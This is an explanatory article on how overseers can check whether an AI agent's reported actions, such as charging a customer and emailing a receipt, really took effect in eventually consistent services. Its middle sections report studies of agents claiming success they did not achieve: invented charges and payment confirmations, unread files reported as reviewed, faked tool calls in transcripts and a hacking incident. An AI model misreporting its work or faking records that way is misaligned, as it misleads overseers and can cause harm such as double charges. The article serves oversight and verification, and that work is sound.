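# Verifying that an AI agent's actions took effect in eventually consistent systems

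## Why a completed action, a delayed one and an invented one can look the same

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by looking up a customer, charging a card, sending an email or changing a record. The model produces only text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out the call over a network and returns the answer to the model as text. A tool call meant to change something outside the agent is called a write. Most writes go to services that other companies run. These services often keep several copies of their data, and the copies don't all update at the same time, so a completed change can fail to show up when someone looks for it.

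The following sections all use the same example. An agent handles billing for a company and reports, "I charged customer C-204 $480 and emailed the receipt." The overseer, meaning the person or program that must decide whether the reported action took effect, searches the payment service for charges to C-204 and the mail account's Sent folder for the receipt. Both searches return no results.

The agent may have invented the charge, as agents sometimes do. But the overseer would get the same two empty searches if the charge had gone through four seconds earlier, or if the request were still in a queue at the payment service. If the overseer orders the charge again and the first one was only delayed, the customer pays twice, for a total of $960.

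### The response and the effect

The effect of a write is the change it makes in the outside system, here a $480 charge on C-204's account. The response is what the harness receives from the service within a time limit: a success message with the charge's identifier, an error, or nothing. The agent's report is a sentence the model writes afterwards.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a tool call with four symbols: the action *a*, the response *r*, the state of the world *S* before the call and the state *S′* after it. They call a tool atomic if the response faithfully encodes the change, written *r* ≡ (*S* → *S′*). With an atomic tool, the action visibly succeeds or fails, and an agent can trust the response. Much work on agents has assumed that tools are atomic, but in real services an action changes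 the world through one path (the effect channel) and news of the change returns through another (the response channel), and either can fail alone.

The four symbols do not include the agent's report of what it did, so the overseer has to add it. A model can write "I charged customer C-204" after a success message, after a timeout, or when the history contains no *a*.

### Old data after a real charge

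Suppose the payment service keeps charges in a main database and copies them to a separate index that it uses for searches. A perfectly healthy charge might then go like this:

- **12:00:00** The harness sends the charge request.
- **12:00:01** The service commits the charge, which means that it makes the charge final on its side, and sends back a success message.
- **12:00:05** The overseer searches for charges to C-204. The search reads the index, which does not have the new charge yet, and returns an empty list.
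- **12:00:40** The copy reaches the index.
- **12:00:45** The overseer repeats the search and finds the charge.

The 39 seconds between the commit and the charge's appearance in the index are the visibility lag. The times are made up, but their order of magnitude is realistic. The payment company Stripe warns developers against searching immediately after making a charge, and gives the normal delay as under a minute. Its reference page, *Search charges*, adds that new data can run up to an hour behind during outages, and that a query with no matches returns an empty array. A search can therefore return the same empty array for a thirty-second-old charge and for one that never existed.

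This behaviour is usually called eventual consistency. It guarantees that if updates to a piece of data stop, all reads will eventually return the last value written, but it sets no limit on how long that takes. Doug Terry coined the phrase in 1995 for the case where all copies of an object end up with the same value. He later said that "eventual convergence" would have been the better name, as Pat Helland recounts in *Don't Get Stuck in the CON Game (V3)*.

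Engineers accept the delay because extra copies spread the load of reading and keep the system answering when a machine or a link fails. Whether a read can miss a completed write depends on the number of copies (*N*), the number that must confirm a write before it counts as complete (*W*), and the number that a read consults (*R*). If *W* + *R* > *N*, the copies that confirm the write and those that the read consults must overlap, so the read reaches at least one up-to-date copy. With three copies, *W* = *R* = 2 meets this condition. Setting *W* = *R* = 1 makes writes and reads faster, but a read just after a write may reach a copy that has not received it yet.

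Lag depends on how a record is read, and one service can offer several ways to read it. Chargebee's *Read consistency* explains that retrieving a single record from its billing service returns the current state, including every write completed before the request, while listing records may leave out a recent write. But to retrieve a charge, the overseer needs its identifier, which normally arrives in the response to the call that created it. If that response was lost, or the agent never made the call, the overseer has no identifier and must use lists and searches instead.

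Some systems also guarantee that a program will always see its own writes, often only within one session, while everyone else gets the ordinary eventual guarantee. Under that rule, the agent could find the charge at 12:00:05 while the overseer, searching in the same second from a different session, finds nothing, even though neither has made a mistake.

### Visibility lag and in-flight time

Visibility lag starts at the commit. In-flight time is the time a request spends before the commit, on the network or in a queue at the service. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases a search returns nothing at first and returns the charge later.

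*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a study of how agents recover when a write seems to fail, distinguishes the delay before a request commits from the delay before a committed write becomes visible. With a visibility lag of λ, a read at time *t* shows only what committed before *t* − λ. If the harness gives up on a call at time *t*₀ and the request commits δ later, the effect becomes visible at about *t*₀ + δ + λ. Some services, such as Stripe, give a figure for λ in their documentation, but few publish any upper limit on how long a request can stay in flight.

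Li's test environment, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing and mail, and injects faults into them. In one fault, the agent sees a timeout while the request is still in flight, and the request commits 90 seconds after the harness sent it. The simulated Sent folder lags by another 120 seconds, so a delayed email becomes searchable 210 seconds after sending. An agent that waits the documented 120 seconds after the timeout and then searches will always look too early, because the lag starts at the commit, which comes after the timeout. In 123 episodes with such a late commit, the agent waited at least a minute before sending the write again, and all 123 ended in a duplicate. In nearly all of them, the agent had counted the documented lag from the error message.

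Even a read with no lag can mislead. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a query can report the current count correctly while an older request is still on its way. For example, a query could correctly show no charge a minute before the older request creates one.

### What may lie behind the empty search

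Li lists five possible outcomes of a write: absent, committed, late, partial and duplicated. An overseer needs to split "absent" in two, because it covers both a call the agent never made and a call that got lost on the way.

| Hidden state | What happened | What the agent receives | What the overseer's search shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sent | No request left the harness | Nothing from the service | Empty, now and later |
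| Sent and lost | The request left the harness, but the service never carried it out | A timeout or an error | Empty, now and later |
| Still in flight | The request is on the network or in a queue | A timeout | Empty now; the charge appears after the commit and the lag |
| Committed, not yet visible | The charge is final, but the copy behind the search lacks it | A success message, or a timeout if the acknowledgement went missing | Empty now; the charge appears after the lag |
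| Partly done | Only some of the intended changes happened | A success message, an error or a timeout | Empty or incomplete now; incomplete later |
| Done twice | The service carried out the same charge two times | Often an ordinary success message | Empty, one charge or two now; two later |

The agent's sentence about C-204 covers two writes, each with its own row. The charge may have committed while the email got lost, or the other way round.

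Partial effects are hard to catch because a search still finds something. Mansoor and colleagues describe services that return a success code after applying only part of a change. In one of their test tasks, an invoice record may exist but lack required fields, and an overseer who checks only that the record exists would pass it. Double execution can be even harder to notice. When the network layer delivers one request twice, which engineers call redelivery, the agent sees a normal success and has no reason to check again.

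After a timeout, the agent cannot tell whether its request was lost, is still in flight, or committed without the acknowledgement coming back. Li calls two states observation-equivalent if the response is equally likely under both and every read made before the effect becomes visible returns the same result. In LIMBO, Li tested this by comparing the agent's first action after the timeout in matched pairs of simulated worlds that differed only in whether the timed-out write had committed. The first action agreed in 87% of pairs, compared with 82% for two separate runs of the same world. The models therefore detected no sign of the hidden state, and a more capable model would not have either, because the responses were identical byte for byte.

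### Why a timeout does not mean failure

A timeout shows only that the harness stopped waiting. The service may have finished the work, may be about to start it, or may never have received the request.

This problem long predates AI agents. *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (Birrell and Nelson, 1984) describes a package, built at Xerox, that let a program run a procedure on another computer almost as if it were local. If the call returned, the procedure was guaranteed to have run exactly once. If the caller got an exception instead, the procedure had run either once or not at all, and "the user is not told which". The package did prevent a second run, because the receiving machine stored the number of each caller's latest call and discarded repeats. Many of the writes that agents make today lack this protection.

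More acknowledgements do not remove the doubt. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) presents the standard argument, the two generals problem, under the name "coordinated attack". Two generals on separate hills win only if they attack together, and they can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes attacking at dawn. A will not attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. B will not attack without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived, so A must acknowledge that, and so on.

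A short proof shows that this never ends. Suppose some plan works with *k* + 1 delivered messages. The general who sends the last one attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the two always attack together, the other general must attack whether or not it arrives, so the last message is unnecessary and *k* messages are enough. Repeating this step reduces the number to zero, which is impossible because B would never have heard of the attack.

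The overseer has an easier problem than the generals. The generals need a guarantee that both will act together, whereas the overseer only needs to learn whether a past action took effect, and a single genuine confirmation from the payment service is enough for that. But as with the generals, the final acknowledgement can be lost whatever scheme the harness and the service use, leaving whoever was waiting for it in doubt.

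It also matters who sends the acknowledgement. Saltzer, Reed and Clark, in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, give the example of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which returned a small packet to the sender whenever it delivered a message. These packets were never very helpful to applications, because a good deal can go wrong between delivering a message and acting on it. Only the target application can confirm whether it acted. In the running case, proof that the request reached the payment company's servers would not be proof of a charge, and a mail server can accept the receipt without it reaching the customer's inbox.

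Saltzer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to duplicate requests. When a system seems to have crashed, its acknowledgement may only have been lost or delayed, and a retry then requests work the system has already done. The network cannot filter out the retry because it looks like a new message.

### When repeating does no harm

How much this matters depends on what happens if the write runs twice. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice leaves the same result as doing it once. Setting the status of C-204 to "paid" is idempotent because the status is still "paid" after a second run. Adding a $480 charge is not, because a second run brings the total to $960. Sending the receipt is not idempotent either, because a second run sends another receipt, which can't be unsent.

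An agent that is unsure whether an idempotent write took effect can usually resend it, although a delayed "set to paid" may land after a colleague has changed the status to "disputed" and overwrite the newer value. Before resending a charge, the agent needs to know what happened to the first attempt, or needs a service that recognises repeats by an idempotency key, an identifier sent with the request. Refunding a double charge does not fully repair the error, and Li still counts it as a duplicate because the customer did pay twice for a while.

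### Where the invented charge differs

Whether a request was lost or never sent hardly matters to an agent deciding whether to retry, because the service has done nothing in either case and the remedy is to send the write. LIMBO is a study of recovery, so Li's analysis of faults excludes episodes in which the agent never attempted the write. The difference matters a great deal to an overseer deciding whether to believe the agent, because a lost request is a network failure, whereas an agent that never sent one has reported a charge it never tried to make.

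Searching the payment service cannot distinguish an invented charge from a real one that is still delayed, because both searches return an empty list. If the request was lost, the list stays empty permanently. For a delayed charge, the harness carried out a call to the payment tool at a definite time, with C-204 and $480 among the arguments, and can keep a record of it. For an invented charge, there was no such call. A record of the call does not prove that the charge happened, because a lost request leaves the same record. But if every call to the payment service has to go through the harness, and the harness logs them all, a missing record leaves only the first row of the table, the invented charge. The overseer can check for the record immediately, without waiting for any copy to catch up.

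## How often agents report success that did not happen

The billing agent's overseer has only the agent's own report until they open a log. Researchers call a report of success a false success if the state of the outside system contradicts it. Published rates of false or misleading reports range from about 2% to about 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the denominator, which may be all sessions, failed tasks, unfinished tasks or tasks with a duplicated write.

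### Three causes of a false report

An agent may report a call it never made or a result it never received, such as a charge identifier that the model made up. Both are called fabricated success.

An agent can also receive evidence of failure and report success anyway. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a run in which an agent was helping a customer with a slow mobile connection. The task required at least 200 megabits per second, and the agent declared the job done after the speed test returned 27.5. In the running case, the equivalent would be a declined card or a timeout that the model reported as a successful charge.

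Sometimes a tool falsely confirms that an action succeeded, and the agent passes this on in good faith. This can happen after a redelivery or a partly completed write. The false confirmation can also come from a subagent, which is another agent to which the main one hands part of a task. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's tested behaviour, acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

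False reports of success can be counted without deciding whether the model meant to deceive, and C-204's account looks the same whether the model lied or guessed. Smyth and colleagues say that an agent overclaims if its final response asserts an action, or a level of completion, that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. The context is the text available to the model, including the results of its calls. This test misses false confirmations from a tool, which only the outside system can contradict. Motive does matter to developers who want to fix the behaviour. In OpenAI's 2025 study of scheming, meaning deliberate deception by a model, the most common failures were simple ones such as claiming to have completed an unfinished task, according to Dataconomy.

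### False success in customer service

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted false successes in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer service for an airline, a shop or a telecoms company and another model plays the customer. The runs came from a public leaderboard and covered eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. After each run, a program compares the final state of the simulated systems with the state the task required. The agents passed 8,146 runs and failed 1,730.

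Advani sorted the failed runs by searching the agent's last message for two sets of phrases. One set signals completion ("successfully", "has been", "all set") and the other signals failure or a hand-off ("I cannot", "unable to process", "transferring you to a human"). A failed run counted as a false success if only completion phrases matched, and as an honest failure if only failure or hand-off phrases matched. Runs that matched both sets or neither were ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. A human reader checked 200 of the false successes and honest failures and agreed with the label in 91.5% of them.

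| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes as a share of failures | False successes as a share of success claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | about 7% |

The last column estimates the share of success claims that were false. It is calculated from Advani's counts, leaving out the ambiguous runs and assuming that every successful run ended with a claim of success. This share is closer to what an overseer needs than the 45% and 47%, which give the chance that an agent claims success when the task has failed. An overseer who hears a claim of success needs to know how likely it is to be false. For the airline and the shop, roughly one claim in nine was false.

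Neither column counts only actions that the agent claimed but never took. If an agent refunds the wrong card and writes that the refund "has been processed", the run fails and the phrase matches. The run then counts as a false success, even though the agent did issue a refund.

The share of false successes among failed runs also varied between models, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the reasoning Advani read, the model tended to argue that the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

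In the telecom domain, the simulated customer can independently check whether a repair worked, which may well have suppressed false claims of success. But telecom is the only one of the three domains that works this way, it produced just 15 false successes, and it differs from the other two in more than this. For example, Wang and colleagues note that 20 telecom tasks require the agent to transfer the customer to a human, and Advani's phrase search counts transfer language as honest failure. Advani therefore treats the 3% telecom figure as an observation that needs testing in more domains, not as proof of a cause.

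### Older agents on AppWorld

Advani's second data set comes from AppWorld, which tests coding agents on tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. When an agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" to a database, so its claim doesn't have to be judged by its wording. Separate tests check whether the apps ended up in the right state. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" whenever they wrote a status, which made the status useless as a self-assessment, so Advani dropped them. In the other two designs, 1,879 failed runs had an explicit status, and the agent had written "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%).

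Those two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, so about 71% of their success reports were false, compared with about 7% on tau2-bench. Most of the gap is probably due to differences in the agents' ability. The AppWorld agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are old models by the standards of late 2026, and they failed most of the tasks. An agent that rarely succeeds has few true successes to report, so the 71% is a poor guide to how often a current billing agent's success reports would be false.

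In the call sequences most typical of false success, the agent made many read calls, such as repeated requests for a list of transactions or saved payment cards, then reported success without making any call that changed something. An agent that looks up C-204 and the card on file, then reports a charge without attempting one, would fit this pattern.

### Reports that lag behind the work

Newer models also make a different mistake. Wang and colleagues added one instruction to tau2-bench, requiring every message to the customer to end with a tag giving the stage of the task. The four stages were still gathering information, ready to act with nothing changed yet, something changed but not finished, and completed. They determined the correct tag for each message by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and reading its state.

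GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 tagged the task's stage correctly at least 87% of the time before acting and after finishing, but only 6% to 12% of the time in the middle of a telecom task. Across the five models that were weakest mid-task, 10% to 18% of the wrong tags marked the task as complete too early. The rest named a stage the task had already left, so the agent was reporting that it had changed nothing when it already had.

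GPT-6 Astra, a later model, tagged every mid-task message correctly once the researchers removed a formatting wrapper around its replies. After the task was complete, it tagged only 48% of messages correctly, and every wrong tag named an earlier stage. Some of these tags may result from treating "completed" as "the customer's problem is solved", which a transfer to a human does not achieve.

An overseer therefore needs to check "I haven't charged the card yet" just as they would check "I charged the card". If they act on a false "not yet", they may charge C-204 twice.

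### Judges and simple classifiers

A common safeguard is to have a second language model, known as a judge, read the agent's transcript and decide whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on tau2-bench with five prompts. One prompt left out the agent's closing message, another supplied a checklist, and a third had the judge go through the transcript turn by turn. Advani also tested three of the judges with the full task specification, which the agent had never seen.

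Each judge answered whether the agent had completed the task and how confident it was, and Advani turned the answer into a suspicion score. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the judge's quality. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false success has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing gets 0.5, a perfect judge gets 1, and a score below 0.5 means that the judge tends to rank the pair in the wrong order.

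The best score on tau2-bench across all judges and prompts was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message removed. Giving it the full specification instead produced 0.63. On AppWorld, the judges saw only the list of calls, plus the task description in some trials, and the best score was 0.54. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 0.37 to 0.27 as Advani gave it more information.

The judges went wrong because they took confident language as evidence. Three of them rated runs with completion phrases as more complete than runs with failure phrases, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the actual outcome. They therefore rated an agent that reported its failure below one that failed but claimed success. AppWorld runs had no closing message, and there the judges treated long, complicated sequences of calls as a sign of success instead.

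Much simpler programs did better than the judges. Advani trained a standard classifier built from decision trees on words and word pairs, weighted by how distinctive each was. On tau2-bench tasks that had not appeared in training, it reached an AUROC of 0.83. The AppWorld version, which used call names instead of words, reached 0.95. If reviewers looked at the 10% of tau2-bench runs that the classifier scored highest, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. Half of the runs the classifier flagged were false alarms.

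The tau2-bench labels came from phrases in the closing message, so a classifier that reads the same message could partly be relearning the phrase list. Advani checked this by training on everything except the closing message, and the score barely changed (0.92 against 0.93, in an easier test than the one behind the 0.83). The classifier also learns vocabulary specific to one business. When trained on airline runs and tested on retail, or the reverse, it scored only about 0.67.

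The AppWorld scores are less useful because Advani compared false successes only with honest failures, so every run in the comparison had failed. A live overseer can already tell those two groups apart by reading the status the agent wrote. The 0.95 does not measure how well false successes can be separated from real ones, which is the difficult part.

### Claims about reading files

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to test whether agents report work they have not done, even when their tools work and the task is possible. They asked 12 agents, including ones running on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, to review sets of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files in a scenario fitted within each model's context. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results.

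Even by that lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A judge model then compared each final report with the list of files the agent had and had not opened. In the 774 incomplete runs, 52.8% of the reports explicitly claimed a full review and 27.5% did not mention the unread files. In total, 80.4% were misleading. The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for one version of GPT-5.6. This judge's task was easier than that of Advani's judge because a program had already determined which files the agent opened.

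Each scenario contained between one and four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted to gaps missed 76.8%, but anyone reading their reports would have known to look further.

In a separate experiment with six models, requiring agents to split the work among subagents made them more likely to open every file. But when a review was still incomplete, the agents failed to disclose this 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

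OverclaimBench measures claims about reading, not writes to outside services, so the 80.4% doesn't estimate how often agents falsely report charging a card. Reviewing dozens of files is tedious and skipping some saves work, whereas charging a card usually takes one call. OverclaimBench also uses deliberately demanding scenarios, because simpler ones did not reliably bring out the behaviour. The test does establish that agents make false claims about their own actions even when network problems can't explain them. Opening a local file involves no queue or lag, and the transcript shows whether it happened.

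Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Fortune (2026) about a similar case in ordinary use. A user gave Anthropic's Claude Code 80 files to check and fix, and it reported all 80 as done after opening only 11. Such cases seem to be much rarer across everyday work. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. That figure counts only severe cases, as a share of all sessions, including those in which the agent had no failure to misreport.

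### Success reported after a double charge

The highest rate comes from Li's experiments in LIMBO. At the end of each episode, the agent reported a status and listed any operations whose outcome it considered uncertain. In 1,279 episodes, at least one write had taken effect more times than it should have. The agent reported "completed" in 90% of these episodes, and in 80% it also listed no uncertain operations.

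The 90% shows how seldom the report reveals a duplicate, not how often duplicates happen, since Li caused the faults on purpose. After a redelivery, the agent had no way of knowing about the duplicate. After a late commit, it had reason to list the first attempt as uncertain, because it had seen a timeout before it sent the write again. In the running case, "I charged customer C-204 $480" would be true but incomplete, because the customer would have paid twice.

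### From a false belief to real actions

A false report can do further damage if the agent then acts on it. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes such a case from joint tests by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The agent had to book flights on a simulated website and then enter them in a calendar.

The agent reached the payment page and clicked the Pay button. The browser tool returned an instruction to take a snapshot, which would have shown what had changed on the page. The agent waited instead, then wrote that it could see a dialog confirming the payment. No tool output contained that dialog, and the next snapshot still showed the payment form. After another click and another wait without a snapshot, the agent wrote that it could see the reservation details. It then created two real events in Google Calendar,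 with a reservation number, flight times and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete.

An overseer who checked the calendar would have found both flights. Those entries had been written successfully, but they were no evidence of a booking, because the agent had created them on the false assumption that the flights were booked. With C-204, the agent could similarly mistakenly email a receipt for a charge that never happened. Finding that receipt in the Sent folder would prove only that the agent sent an email. Each write needs its own check against the service that was supposed to carry it out.

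In another run, an agent emailed a new employee and wrote that the staff handbook was attached. The call that sent the email contained no attachment, and the agent had noted earlier that it would not be able to attach the file. A judge model caught this false claim. Baek and colleagues had given the judge the tool calls and a list of specific yes-or-no criteria for the task. Checking those criteria is a narrower job than deciding from a whole transcript whether the agent succeeded.

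### What developers have disclosed

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data, and set out how it would report such incidents in future (Constantin, 2026, *Not solved*). In one case from testing, a model tried to upload files it had created to the internet solely so that it could cite them as sources (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI shares new cases of 'concerning behaviour' in its AI*). If it had succeeded, anyone who followed the citation would have found a real file, much as the overseer of the booking agent would have found real calendar entries.

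System cards now have a separate category for false reports of success. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

OpenAI attributed false claims by o3, a 2025 model, about its own actions to training graders that had rewarded attempts that only looked successful. To fix this, it trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. Smyth and colleagues suspect that a grader that sees only the final report may score an honest admission of partial work below a false claim of full work, though they did not test this.

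A model may also have a reason to tamper with its transcript if graders inspect it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, of an incident in which OpenAI agents tried to game a test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A record that the agent can write to may therefore show a charge request that the harness never sent.

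## Before the action: defining the expected effect and learning what the service guarantees

The overseer can't settle the C-204 case from the agent's report or from a transcript the agent can write to, so they have to check the payment service itself. Suppose a search there finds a $480 charge. It could be the one the agent reported, last month's payment of the same amount, or one a colleague entered by hand ten minutes earlier. The overseer may have no way to tell which unless the harness attached an identifier to the request before sending it.

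Before the write, therefore, the overseer or the developer who sets up the harness specifies the expected effect in a form that a program can test. They also find out what the service promises about the tool, such as how soon a new charge shows up in a search and whether anyone can undo the charge. These promises, called the tool contract, limit what any later test can show.

### From "a record exists" to a usable test

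A postcondition is a precise statement about the outside system that is true if the action fully took effect. Mansoor and colleagues write it as a function *C* of the state *S′* after the action, where *C*(*S′*) is 1 if every expected effect is fully and correctly in place and 0 otherwise. For their invoice task, *C* is 1 if there is a row whose invoice number and amount match those in the tool call.

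For the charge, "a record exists" is far too weak. Each condition added below removes one way of passing by mistake.

| Test so far | A wrong result that still passes |
|---|---|
| A charge to C-204 exists | A $20 charge from last year |
| ... for an amount of 480 | A charge of 480 Canadian dollars |
| ... in US dollars | A declined charge, which many services also keep on record |
| ... with the status "succeeded" | Last month's $480 payment |
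| ... with this action's operation identifier | This charge plus a second one for the same invoice |
| ... and no other charge for the invoice | None of the above |

The finished postcondition might read: "Exactly one charge exists for invoice 8841, counting refunded ones. It has operation identifier inv-8841-charge, customer C-204, amount 48,000, currency USD and status 'succeeded'." The amount for this $480 charge is 48,000 because payment services such as Stripe use the currency's smallest unit, here cents. A test that looked for 480 would reject the correct charge and accept one for $4.80.

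The expected values should come from the invoice. Mansoor and colleagues' test compares the stored amount with the amount in the tool call, so it catches a write that the service only partly applied but can't catch a wrong call. If the invoice was for $840 and the agent swapped two digits, the service would charge $480 and the test would pass. Mansoor and colleagues also point out that no system can work out the postcondition from the call alone, so someone who knows the task has to write it.

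The postcondition above includes refunded charges because Li counts a double charge with one refund as a duplicate, and a test that counted only standing charges would miss it. The count also has to cover the whole invoice, because if the agent creates a new identifier when it retries, a search for the original identifier finds one charge even though the customer has paid twice.

A postcondition can easily omit how many times an effect should occur. In Mansoor and colleagues' other task, the agent creates a customer record, activates it and sends exactly one welcome message. Their written postcondition covers the customer's status and activation time but not messages. At the highest fault level, the agent using their verification wrapper succeeded in all 25 runs but duplicated a side effect in 20% of them.

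Some postconditions also need a clause about what must stay the same. In one of Li's tasks, the agent has to refund a duplicate charge and keep the original. An agent that refunds both makes the requested refund but also cancels a payment the customer owed.

The receipt needs its own postcondition, for example that the Sent folder contains exactly one message to C-204's address with the receipt number for invoice 8841. Zhu and colleagues combine such tests by giving each operation *i* a count *x*ᵢ and a required value *g*ᵢ, and calling the task achieved in state *s* if

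*G*(*s*) = ⋀ᵢ (*x*ᵢ(*s*) = *g*ᵢ),

where the large ⋀ means that every equation must hold. For the agent's sentence about C-204, both the charge count and the email count must equal 1. A required value can also be 0, for something that should be gone by the end, such as an old configuration that a new one replaces.

### An identifier for the operation

An operation identifier identifies one intended effect. The harness creates it before the write, sends it with the request and reuses it for every retry. The charge's own number can't replace it because that number arrives in the response, which may be lost.

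The network request number is no better. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic released in 2024. Its July 2026 revision removed the means of resuming a broken response. According to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a broken connection now loses the pending request, and the client (the harness's end of the connection) must send it again under a new request number. By then the payment service may already have made the charge, and nothing in the new number connects the two attempts. In May, the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) had warned that MCP does not directly enforce idempotency, so this is left to client developers, who may do it badly or overlook it.

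Amazon's EC2, a service that rents out virtual machines, has a field for an operation identifier, called *clientToken*. AWS defines it as a unique, case-sensitive string of at most 64 ASCII characters that the caller provides. EC2 includes the token in its description of the machine, so a caller who never received the response can still find what the request created. If the caller leaves the field empty, the request gets a random token, which doesn't help an overseer who has no record of it.

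If a service has no such field, the harness can often put the identifier elsewhere, such as in a charge's free-form metadata or a receipt's subject line. The overseer should confirm in advance that the service stores the identifier there and returns it on a read.

The harness should fill in the identifier itself, because ordinary software can copy a string perfectly every time and models don't do so reliably. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave 38 models 33 tasks in which they had to pass on items such as signed web addresses and session tokens, unaltered and before they expired. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 77.8% of runs, though newer models may do better.

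### True, false and unknown

A postcondition is either true or false of the payment service, but the overseer's reads of the service may be out of date. Mansoor and colleagues' verifier, the program that tests the postcondition, can therefore return true, false or unknown. The verifier only reads data, so the overseer can run it as often as they like.

Zhu and colleagues' recovery planner contains a way to make the three answers exact. The planner keeps a set *B* of every hidden state that fits what it has observed. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, it updates the set to

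*B*ₙₑₓₜ = { *f*(*s*, *a*) : *s* in *B*, and *s* would have produced *o* },

where *f* gives the state that follows from *s* after the action. In other words, it moves every candidate state forward and deletes those that would have produced a different observation. A verifier can use the same set. It should answer "true" if the postcondition will hold in every remaining state once all pending requests have finished, "false" if it will hold in none of them, and "unknown" otherwise.

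Suppose the charge request timed out. Leaving redelivery aside, *B* contains three states: the request was lost, it is still in flight, or the charge committed but the acknowledgement was lost. The overseer then makes a read that is certain to include every committed charge, and it finds none, which removes the committed state from *B*. The answer is still "unknown", because a lost request will never produce a charge but one in flight still could. It becomes "false" only if the service guarantees that it finishes or drops every request within, say, 60 seconds, and another such read after that time also finds no charge.

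The planner assigns probabilities to the states and uses them to choose its next step, but it never drops a state from its safety checks just because it is unlikely. If an observation fits none of the states, the planner stops with an error, which means one of the overseer's assumptions was wrong. For example, if a charge appears an hour after the supposed 60-second limit, the limit was wrong.

An out-of-date read can sometimes be conclusive. Copies of a database normally receive only committed data, so a charge that appears in a slow search index did happen. If the index shows two charges for invoice 8841, the postcondition is false, however old the index is. But one visible charge doesn't prove there is only one, because a second may not have reached the index yet. A visible "succeeded" may also be out of date if someone has refunded the charge since. In the C-204 case, if the overseer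 finds the charge after 45 seconds, it can say that the charge happened, but not yet that it happened exactly once.

A final refusal also justifies the answer "false". If the service reports that the bank declined the card, and its documentation makes clear that the service will not retry, that request will not produce a charge. A timeout or a general server error does not count as a final refusal.

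The final report must preserve any "unknown" from the verifier. Mansoor and colleagues' procedure waits and tries again after an "unknown", which is sensible, but it returns "failure" when it runs out of attempts. An overseer who is told "failure" would have good reason to order the charge again. The final reports in Li's experiments are a better model because they list uncertain operations separately.

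### What different reads can show

Services differ in what they guarantee about reads, and many offer several kinds. The weakest common guarantee is eventual consistency, which Amazon EC2 provides. AWS's *Eventual consistency in the Amazon EC2 API* explains that if a program creates a virtual machine and immediately uses its identifier in another command, EC2 may return an error that the identifier was not found. AWS adds, "This does not mean the instance does not exist."

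The same error is more dangerous after a deletion. If an agent shuts down a machine and the overseer's postcondition is "the machine no longer exists", a "not found" response looks like success, but AWS warns that the machine could still be running and costing money. An overseer that trusts a "not found" from an eventually consistent read can therefore wrongly conclude that a new charge failed or that a deletion worked.

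The meaning of "not found" also depends on how long ago the resource was created. Terraform is a widely used program that creates cloud resources from configuration files. The contributor guidance for its AWS provider, the part that communicates with Amazon's services, treats "not found" immediately after creation as a probable delay and has the program try again. If the resource has existed for some time, the same response means that somebody has deleted it. Terraform can distinguish the two cases because it records what it has just created, and an overseer needs the same kind of record for each write.

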